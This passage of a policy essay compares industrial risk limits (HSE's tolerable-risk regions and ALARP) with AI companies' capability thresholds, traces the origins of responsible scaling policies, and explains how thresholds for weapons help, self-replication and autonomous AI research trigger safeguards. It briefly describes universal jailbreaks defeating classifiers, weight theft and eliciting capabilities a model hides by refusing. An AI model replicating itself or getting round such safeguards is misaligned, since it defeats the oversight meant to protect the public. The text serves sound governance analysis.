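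Weld's other point, that danger depends more on a system's autonomy than on its intelligence, is harder to answer. A trading program that places its own trades is far more likely to lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone notices, as Knight Capital's system did, than an equally intelligent one that only recommends trades to a human dealer. Capping how much the first program can trade per minute might remove most of that risk at little cost, so by Soares's rule the cap could be a better investment than years of research on the program's reasoning. Intelligence still matters. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Conn that as technology becomes more capable, it becomes easier to misuse or its misuse has more drastic effects. To estimate the probability and severity in the formula, a planner needs to know both what a system can do and what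 its owners allow it to do.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of dangerous industries consider more than expected impact when they decide how much protection is enough. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes these decisions. HSE objects that a pure comparison of costs and benefits puts no upper limit on risk. It believes society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences would be too extreme, however unlikely they are.

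HSE therefore divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, an activity may go ahead, whatever its benefits, only if its operator reduces the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so small that HSE usually requires no further reduction. In the tolerable region between them, people accept a risk in return for the activity's benefits, as long as the operator keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

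HSE puts numbers on these boundaries but warns against using them rigidly. For a member of the public, an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Because these limits apply to each individual's risk, they can miss a catastrophe. Lin's extinction risk threatens everyone at once, but it gives each person a one-in-100-million chance of dying this year, a hundredth of the broadly acceptable limit.

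HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The 10% accident risk is 500 times that limit. A planner would have to extend the limit to apply it to extinction. If she keeps the expected deaths constant at 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01 a year, the limit for 8 billion deaths is about one in 800 billion a year, and Lin's risk is 8,000 times too high. But this extension brings back the expected-impact formula and its problems. HSE based the original limit on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and says it may not be valid even for a burst dam.

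An AI regulator has no obvious number to copy from other regulators, because their limits on acceptable risk can differ by a factor of 100,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the difference may reflect different benefits and costs of protection.

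Within the tolerable region, ALARP determines how much more an operator must do. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The operator compares the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and must reduce it unless these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE considers £1 million obviously too much to spend to save five workers from bruised knees, but obviously reasonable to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

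ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so a measure that halves the accident risk and prevents 50 expected deaths is worth about £50 million. An operator could refuse to pay £60 million for it under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but would probably have to pay under ALARP, because £60 million is more than the benefit but hardly grossly disproportionate to it. HSE has no formula for where gross disproportion begins, but the larger the risk, the more the cost may exceed the benefit before the operator can refuse. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and think it can make people too risk-averse and stifle innovation.

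Principle 21 uses the single word "commensurate" to cover three standards, which can be used together because they apply to different decisions. A maximum risk determines whether an activity may go ahead. ALARP determines how far the operator must reduce a risk that is below the maximum. Soares's marginal benefit determines which of several risks a limited budget should go to first.

Nuclear regulation shows that "commensurate" can still guide practical decisions. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation uses the word repeatedly in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). An operator must have a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that its site is safe, and the detail should be commensurate with the significance of the risks. Inspectors choose what to examine on the same basis. The word is no more precise here than in principle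 21, but people can apply it consistently because each operator needs a licence, the law requires a safety case, and an inspector has the authority to judge whether it is adequate.

### What works when nobody can estimate the probability

A maximum risk of one in 10 million is of little use if one expert puts the risk at one in a billion and another at one in a hundred, because nobody can tell whether an activity exceeds the limit. Judging marginal benefit is hard for a similar reason, since a planner has to know how much each measure would lower the probability. ALARP requires the same estimate when an operator works from first principles. In most industries, HSE avoids that calculation by comparing the operator's precautions with established good practice, but a new technology may have no good practice to compare with.

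If planners considered only severity, every imaginable route to extinction would deserve the same maximum effort. HSE warns that planning for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality causes needless alarm and costs far more than it is worth. However, HSE also accepts that uncertainty may require more attention to the consequences than to the likelihood, and ONR lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard when the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain.

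Governments could also look for measures that help in many different futures, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. In a small trial, they rated what governments might need to do in a range of AI crises and compared rules for setting priorities, such as choosing measures that never backfire or insuring against the worst case. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and taking joint international action near the top. If that holds up, a government could begin before it agrees on any probability. The evidence is thin, though, because the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 possible government functions.

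Workplace safety is a closer model for AI companies. For many toxic substances, nobody can calculate how likely a given exposure is to make a worker ill. HSE therefore uses dose as a substitute for risk. Scientists look for the highest dose at which they observe no harm, and set the limit lower to allow for poor data and for differences between animals and people. An employer then measures the concentration in the air and compares it with the limit, without having to estimate how likely anyone is to become ill.

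A capability threshold can play the same part for AI, because a company can test what a model is able to do even when it cannot estimate how much harm will follow. To see what this achieves, it helps to separate two probabilities:

probability of harm = probability that AI gains the ability × probability of harm if it does

Suppose an optimist gives next year's models a 1% chance of being able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and a pessimist gives them a 50% chance. Both think that releasing such a model without safeguards would carry a 2% chance of a serious attack. The optimist therefore puts the overall risk at 0.02% and the pessimist puts it at 1%, so they would disagree about how much to spend on prevention now. But if tests show that a model has the ability, both estimates become 2%. They can agree today on what its developer must do in that case, without settling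 whose forecast is right. Mengesha and colleagues compare such commitments to tripwires, which work even if nobody can predict when something will cross them.

With the tripwire, nobody has to forecast capability, but somebody still has to judge the 2%. Without that judgement, a company cannot say why an ability should require safeguards or how strong they should be. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely it was to do so, and warned that this could make thresholds too strict. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. Their main reason is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to draw on. Companies know what their models can do, while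 governments know more about who might attack. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

The comparison with toxic substances is limited because toxicologists can give animals increasing doses to see where harm begins, but nobody can release increasingly capable models to find out which one causes a catastrophe. The first AI thresholds therefore have to come from expert judgement about how an attack or accident might happen, and companies should expect to revise them.

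Weld's objection also applies, because a threshold for intelligence would have missed Knight Capital's simple trading system. Companies can partly answer it by testing for specific dangerous abilities, including the ability to act without human help. But these tests don't measure what a model's owner permits it to do, so a company also needs rules about access and permissions.

A threshold also does not specify when a company should start preparing. If adequate protection takes a year to build and the company begins only when a model reaches the threshold, it must either hold the model back for a year or run it without the protection. The optimist and the pessimist can agree on the rule and still disagree about whether to start building the protection now.

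## Did the Asilomar principles lead to capability thresholds?

The policies that AI companies began to publish in September 2023 depend on capability thresholds, which the Asilomar principles do not contain. Both the principles and the policies express concern about catastrophe, uncertainty about how capable AI will become, and the belief that precautions should grow with the danger. Calling the principles a forerunner of the policies could mean that they helped to cause the policies, that people with the same outlook wrote both, or only that the principles came first.

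The best evidence that the Asilomar principles led to capability thresholds would be a policy that cites the principles, or a policy author who remembers drawing on them. It would be weaker evidence if the same people worked on both, or if the policies repeated an idea so unusual that it probably came from the principles. Resemblance alone is very weak evidence. British inspectors were matching precautions to danger in factories and nuclear plants long before 2017, so someone who had never heard of Asilomar could easily write a policy that resembles principle 21.

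### What people did with the principles

The principles had their most visible effect in politics. In 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, led a resolution, ACR 215, that supported all 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), and the Secretary of State entered the resolution in the official record on 7 September. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and places no requirements on companies.

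Legislators tried to renew the endorsement in June 2023 with ACR 96, which a California State Assembly committee analysis called "virtually identical" to the resolution the state adopted in 2018. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. Nine days later the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, the last step in the legislative history listed by CalMatters (2023). The copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is labelled "Enacted 2024-11-30". But the two-year session ended that day and unfinished measures lapsed, so ACR 96 was almost certainly mislabelled and never adopted.

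When California later passed SB-53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, it had more specific material to work from than the Asilomar principles. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe AI companies' frontier safety frameworks as a foundation for SB-53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the most direct attempt to turn the principles into a demand. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter quoted the Importance principle and added that "this level of planning and management is not happening". It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Selman, Yampolskiy, Soares and Price.

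The letter came much closer to an operational rule than the principle it quoted. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. This capability trigger was poorly defined, because a new model might be better than GPT-4 at programming and worse at chemistry, and FLI gave no way to decide whether such a model was "more powerful". The pause was to be "public and verifiable", but the letter did not say who would verify it. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

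FLI's proposed six-month pause is a documented case of an Asilomar principle leading to a proposed limit on capability, but the limit worked differently from the thresholds that companies later adopted. FLI set the limit at GPT-4 because it was the most powerful model available, and did not claim that the next model would have any particular dangerous ability. A company with excellent safeguards would have had to stop along with everyone else. The laboratories were meant to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, so FLI left deciding which safeguards each system needed for later.

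The companies did not pause. FLI's list of prominent signatories included three research scientists from DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that published the first frameworks later that year.

### How thresholds took shape

The testing that thresholds require had begun before FLI published its letter. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it disclosed that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, had tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. In May 2023 *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities and for the inclination to use them, and basing decisions about training and release on the results. Christiano was a co-author, as were researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July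 several companies promised the White House to test their models for self-replication, among other things.

These tests did not commit a company to act on a bad result. Anthropic (2023) made such a commitment on 19 September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A week later, ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023). The team has since become a separate organisation called METR. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* explained the general idea that a developer should specify in advance which capabilities its current protections can handle, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

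Although Anthropic published first, the idea came from ARC. Anthropic wrote that it designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In a later statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said that ARC had initially suggested such policies. METR credited Christiano with much of the policies' "intellectual content and design", and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

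The Pause letter may have affected how people received this idea. METR wanted RSPs to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since a company would stop only if tests found a dangerous ability. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger went further, complaining that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy and offering RSPs as the concrete proposal they lacked. Later in October 2023, METR revised its page after readers worried that people would take RSPs as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause. The supporters of RSPs were therefore arguing in a debate that the letter had helped to start. This gives principle 20 an indirect role, but it doesn't show that the letter gave Christiano or Anthropic the idea.

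OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. It acknowledged other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to METR's page. The British government had meanwhile taken up the approach under the name "Responsible Capability Scaling", which Anthropic welcomed in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Google DeepMind (2024) used the British name when it published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, which it described as "informed by the broader conversation" on the subject.

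DeepMind published its framework a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul, where it planned to discuss the framework, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

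The Seoul wording describes a risk threshold, so it is closer to principle 21 than a pure capability threshold would be, but companies could meet it with the capability thresholds they already had. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) described the rules of its 2023 framework. Seoul mostly confirmed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing, but it gave companies without a framework a new reason to write one. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and say that many modelled theirs on its RSP. Anthropic (2026) says on its page about the policy that it wanted to offer an example others could draw on.

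### The evidence for influence

The word "Asilomar" does not appear in Anthropic's first RSP, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, METR's account, or the main text of Google DeepMind's first framework.

These documents name some of their sources, though companies don't have to list every influence on a policy. Besides ARC Evals, Anthropic credits government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, and a forthcoming report on protecting model weights from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI links to its charter and to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its statement from February 2023. FLI had quoted that statement in the Pause letter because it said independent review might at some point be important before training future systems. A company that had consciously worked from the Asilomar principles could easily have cited them too, so the omission means more than it would if the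 documents named no sources.

METR's account says that RSPs can help developers move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". This could refer to the Asilomar principles, which lacked specific commitments, but METR doesn't say which principles it means. By 2023 Google and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also had well-known AI principles, and METR may have meant only a general attitude of caution.

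The personal connections are stronger. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all attended the conference, and were running OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind when those companies published their frameworks. Hassabis had also signed the principles. Christiano is the most important link, because METR gives him much of the credit for RSPs. The Future of Life Institute's programme lists him, then at OpenAI, as a speaker on 5 January 2017. But he spoke in a session for researchers with FLI grants, so the programme doesn't show whether he helped draft the principles or voted on them.

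These connections are less persuasive because the field was small. In 2017 few people worked on catastrophic risk from AI, and FLI invited many of them. The people who wrote company policies on the subject six years later were likely to have attended Asilomar, or to know someone who had, whether or not the principles influenced the policies. Some of them were already concerned about these risks before the conference. Amodei, for example, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems might cause accidents.

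Anca Dragan provides a better test, because she discussed the principles with Conn in 2017 and later helped introduce one of the frameworks. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy. It described the policy as following the "emerging approach" of Responsible Capability Scaling and said that Google's AI Principles were at the heart of the company's work. Dragan certainly knew the Asilomar list and had an opportunity to credit it, but the announcement named other sources. This doesn't prove that she had forgotten Asilomar, because a company announcement will naturally prefer the company's own principles. The current edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still refers to Google's principles and to the wider discussion of such frameworks. Google published its principles in 2018, so the Asilomar list might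 have influenced them, but that would need separate evidence.

Support for the Asilomar principles also didn't reliably lead to a framework. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2018 that AI research leaders at Facebook, Apple, DeepMind and OpenAI had endorsed them. Facebook's parent company, Meta, published its first framework in February 2025, after it had signed the Seoul commitments. The timing fits a response to Seoul much better than one to a list that Facebook's researchers had supported eight years earlier.

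The remaining possibility is that the policies carried over a distinctive idea. Anthropic's first RSP sounds like principle 19 when it warns that "it is not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models", but this warning is about testing. A tester who fails to get a model to do something cannot be sure that a more skilful person would fail too, so Anthropic concludes that its testers should use nearly the best methods they have. Principle 19 is about how capable AI will become in future, and its reason for caution is the lack of expert consensus. A tester could arrive at Anthropic's warning from experience, without drawing on principle 19.

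Principle 22 is a closer match, although people rarely link it to capability thresholds. Under that principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It has the basic form of a capability threshold because it requires particular precautions for a particular kind of system. The first frameworks set thresholds for the same two abilities. Anthropic's next safety level began when a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. OpenAI assigned its "critical" level to a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" or do AI research fully autonomously, and Google DeepMind set levels for both self-replication and the automation of AI research.

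Even here the two differ, because Principle 22 covers systems that people design to improve or copy themselves, while the frameworks cover any model that can do so. A chatbot that gained the ability by accident would fall under the frameworks but arguably not under the principle. The worry about self-improving machines is also much older than either. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and OpenAI used the same phrase in its framework. The idea could have come into both the principles and the frameworks from earlier writers.

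### Other ancestors

Anthropic says it based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. There are four biosafety levels, and laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms must meet a higher one, with stricter rules on access, equipment and air flow. ASLs are likewise numbered sets of precautions, with each level adding to the one below. An "ASL-3 model" is informal shorthand for a model that needs the ASL-3 safeguards.

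Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Scientists can study the pathogens covered by the highest biosafety levels before deciding how to contain them, but higher ASLs are for AI systems that nobody has built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define each new level before training a model that had reached the one below. It also expected to need levels beyond the fourth, where the biological scale stops.

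Biosafety levels connect Anthropic's safety levels to an earlier Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. The research guidelines that followed that meeting set out four levels of physical containment, matched to the hazard of each experiment. American health officials used a similar four-level scale when they published the modern biosafety levels in 1984. They also drew on older classifications of dangerous microbes, so the 1975 conference was only one source. Even so, its link to Anthropic's safety levels is easier to document than any link from the 2017 conference.

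Safety cases, the structured arguments that nuclear operators must provide, help a company judge whether its protection is good enough. Google DeepMind uses one at the second of its three higher levels of protection for released models to decide how robust its safeguards must be. It then releases the model only after testers have shown that the safeguards reach that target. The threshold did not come from safety cases, because they don't determine which capability should require protection.

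Karnofsky gave the underlying logic its best-known name, "if-then commitments", in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. An if-then commitment has the form "if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place". In one of his examples, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help from it.

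The essay appeared a year after the first RSP, so it cannot have been a source for it. But Karnofsky had helped METR present RSPs in 2023, so he was explaining an idea he had already worked on. He later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, according to Williams and Freund. Workplace exposure limits for toxic substances took the same form long before he named it.

### What kind of forerunner

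The evidence does not support the claim that the Asilomar principles caused capability thresholds. Christiano and ARC proposed the approach, Anthropic adopted it with their help, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind acknowledged earlier work. Each of these steps is documented, and none of the documents credits the principles. The Pause letter quotes the principles, but nothing in the record suggests that the first RSP would have been different if FLI had never written them.

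A shared outlook is much easier to show. In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Their three companies published the first three major frameworks within the following year. The statement addresses the same concern as principle 21, and all three men had been at Asilomar. The conference may have strengthened that outlook by making it more respectable for scientists to discuss extinction, or by introducing people who later worked together. Such an influence would come from the meeting rather than the principles, and it would leave few traces in policy documents, so the lack of evidence there does not rule it out.

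The Asilomar principles can therefore be called a forerunner of capability thresholds, if that means an earlier statement by people who shared many of the same concerns. The test for a dangerous ability, the safeguards that must follow, and the promise to stop if those safeguards are missing all came from other sources.

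## How does a capability threshold trigger a safeguard?

To set a capability threshold, a company describes how a disaster could happen, identifies what an AI model would have to be able to do to make it more likely, and decides how much of that ability is too much. It then tests its models for the ability and strengthens its safeguards when a model comes too close to the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but they handle several of these steps differently.

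### From a disaster to a dangerous ability

A *threat model* describes how a particular harm could come about. For known weapons, it starts with a person or small group who wants to kill many people but lacks the training. Very few of the experts who know how to make such weapons want to make them, and an AI model that could stand in for an expert's advice would remove part of that protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, gives two reasons for concern: such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

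OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair.

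Because of the second criterion, a company can leave out a severe danger that it cannot test for. OpenAI has no thresholds for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. OpenAI lists nuclear weapons as a subject that needs more research.

Google DeepMind starts with a threat model and identifies the minimal set of capabilities that an AI model needs to cause the harm. A chemical or biological attack takes more than textbook knowledge. An attacker also has to obtain materials, solve laboratory problems and use the weapon, so OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release.

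Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. Its threshold covers AI systems with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and then use them.

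A model that only saves time for an experienced virologist does not reach this threshold, because the person it helps must have no more than basic training. A model that can help someone poison a single victim does not reach it either, because the harm must be catastrophic. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and does not specify a number of deaths. The threshold in version 2.2 did not require catastrophic harm, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

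The wording does not include a baseline for what people could do without the model. OpenAI compares a model's help with what a beginner could do using the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic has a baseline only for its separate threshold on new kinds of weapons, where it assumes access to the best AI models of 2023.

A fixed baseline matters because progress can come in small steps. Suppose each new model makes a beginner 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. None of them looks like a significant help compared with its predecessor, but after ten models the beginner's chance is about six times as high. A company that compared each new model only with the last one might never find that it had crossed the threshold.

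### Where to set the level

Anthropic does not specify how much help is "significant", and OpenAI's word, "meaningful", is no more exact. A risk threshold could supply a figure. Koessler and colleagues give an example in which an AI system must add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. American aviation already has a limit like those HSE uses. The probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

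To apply such a limit directly to an AI model, a company would need to know how many people will attempt an attack, whether they can get the materials, what other models they could use instead and how often the police will stop them. Capability is easier to measure because the company has the model and can run the same tests on every version before release, then repeat them if the results look odd.

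The computing power used in training is even easier to measure, and a company knows it early, but it is a much poorer guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. The EU's AI Act sets such a filter at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

They also describe how a company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold it has chosen. The company maps the ways the model could lead to the harm, then works out at what level of ability the risk would exceed the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

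With invented numbers, the calculation for known weapons could go like this. Suppose 10 groups of beginners attempt an attack each year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The company decides that its model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. As long as the probabilities are small,

added risk ≈ number of groups × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

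The added risk reaches the limit when the model raises each group's chance from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, so the capability threshold belongs there. If everyone could freely use a model that raised the chance to 1 in a thousand, it would add about 1 percentage point of risk, a hundred times the limit. Its safeguards would therefore have to stop about 99% of these groups from getting its help.

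If there are 100 such groups instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2 in a million and the safeguards have to stop about 99.9%. An AI company has no good way to find out which number is right. Someone also has to estimate a beginner's chance of success from a model's test results. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

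Even a rough limit has some value if the company chooses it in advance. Koessler and colleagues think this would make motivated reasoning harder, since a company that has already built a profitable model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable. The company could also switch to better safeguards as they appear, because the limit would stay the same. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, and the choice involves weighing benefits against harms to the public.

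None of the three companies' frameworks sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm. Google DeepMind comes closest to a risk threshold because its critical level for these weapons requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". It also wants its safeguards to be "proportionate with expected impact", which is almost the wording of principle 21. But testers cannot observe expected harm, so Google DeepMind still has to decide which abilities would produce it.

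### Testing and the margin for error

No company can test this threshold directly, since that would mean having beginners try to build a weapon. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results and can accept them or ask for deeper study, including attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies with human participants and tests by outside organisations.

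A high score does not automatically trigger safeguards, because OpenAI bases the decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An outsider could easily check a fixed score, but a badly designed test could then trigger expensive safeguards for a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Using judgment lets OpenAI correct for a bad test, but also makes it possible to dismiss valid results.

OpenAI tests mainly for biological abilities because it expects biological weapons to do more harm than chemical ones, and it also treats the results as a sign of chemical ability. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore receive less scrutiny than it should.

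The result also depends on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. A model may be able to answer a question it refuses, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI also uses the highest settings and the best available scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better method.

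Companies also need a margin because they do not test continuously. Suppose a score of 80 indicates that a model has reached the threshold, and models usually gain 15 points between full rounds of tests. A model that scores about 65 will probably reach the threshold by the next round, so the company should act at about that score.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer and called for testing every three months. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval to six months, having found that the shorter interval made its teams test more often but less well. Under version 2.2, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, also triggered a full assessment.

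Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch a model that might reach one before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. But if Google DeepMind concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. Moving the threshold is reasonable if it was set too low, but a company under commercial pressure could misuse this option.

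Tests may also leave it unclear whether a model has passed the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how early its staff recognise that a model is likely to cross it.

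### Choosing the safeguards

A beginner could get help with a weapon by asking the model through the company's own product or by using a stolen copy with the protections removed. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections address both routes. In its product, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. Some trusted users, who may need the information for legitimate work, can get exemptions. Anthropic also has people try to defeat its protections, pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and gathers intelligence on attackers. To guard against theft, it has security controls that protect the model's weights.

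The threat model affects how strong each measure has to be. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from many people having access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any subject, was more likely than theft to give them that access. Few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. This argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because a single theft could then give many people access.

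Google DeepMind reasons similarly. It recommends its "security level 2+", which is the second level of RAND's scale plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It does not recommend a higher level for known weapons, because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated theft. The same objection applies, since whoever steals a model may not be the one who misuses it.

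OpenAI organises its safeguards around claims that it must support with evidence. It can claim that users cannot get dangerous help, that monitors will catch misuse before it does too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. To judge its monitoring, it might measure how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. OpenAI used to rerun its tests for dangerous abilities on the model with its safeguards in place, but now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses a direct question in a test may still answer it when a skilled attacker disguises it.

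OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not specify how good these results have to be. In the invented calculation above, this leaves open whether safeguards must stop 99% of the groups or 99.9%. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could reply that no one yet knows how to measure safeguards so precisely, but then nobody outside the company can tell when they are insufficient.

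### Training, internal use and release

Safeguards against misuse matter most when a company releases a model, because beginners who want to build a weapon are mostly outside the company. Protection against theft has to come earlier, because a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. If the model itself might cause harm, internal use can be dangerous too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns isolated environments to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment at scale to the period after release.

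The frameworks attach their chemical and biological thresholds to these stages in different ways:

| Framework | What the model can do | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Apply ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | For training and deployment, with temporary measures if the safeguards are not ready |
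| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same, for chemical and biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Continuously |
| OpenAI, High | Help a novice create a known threat | Meet its High standard for security and for safeguards against misuse | Security during development; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | Stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | During development |
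| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Reach adequate security and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Security during development; misuse safeguards before release |

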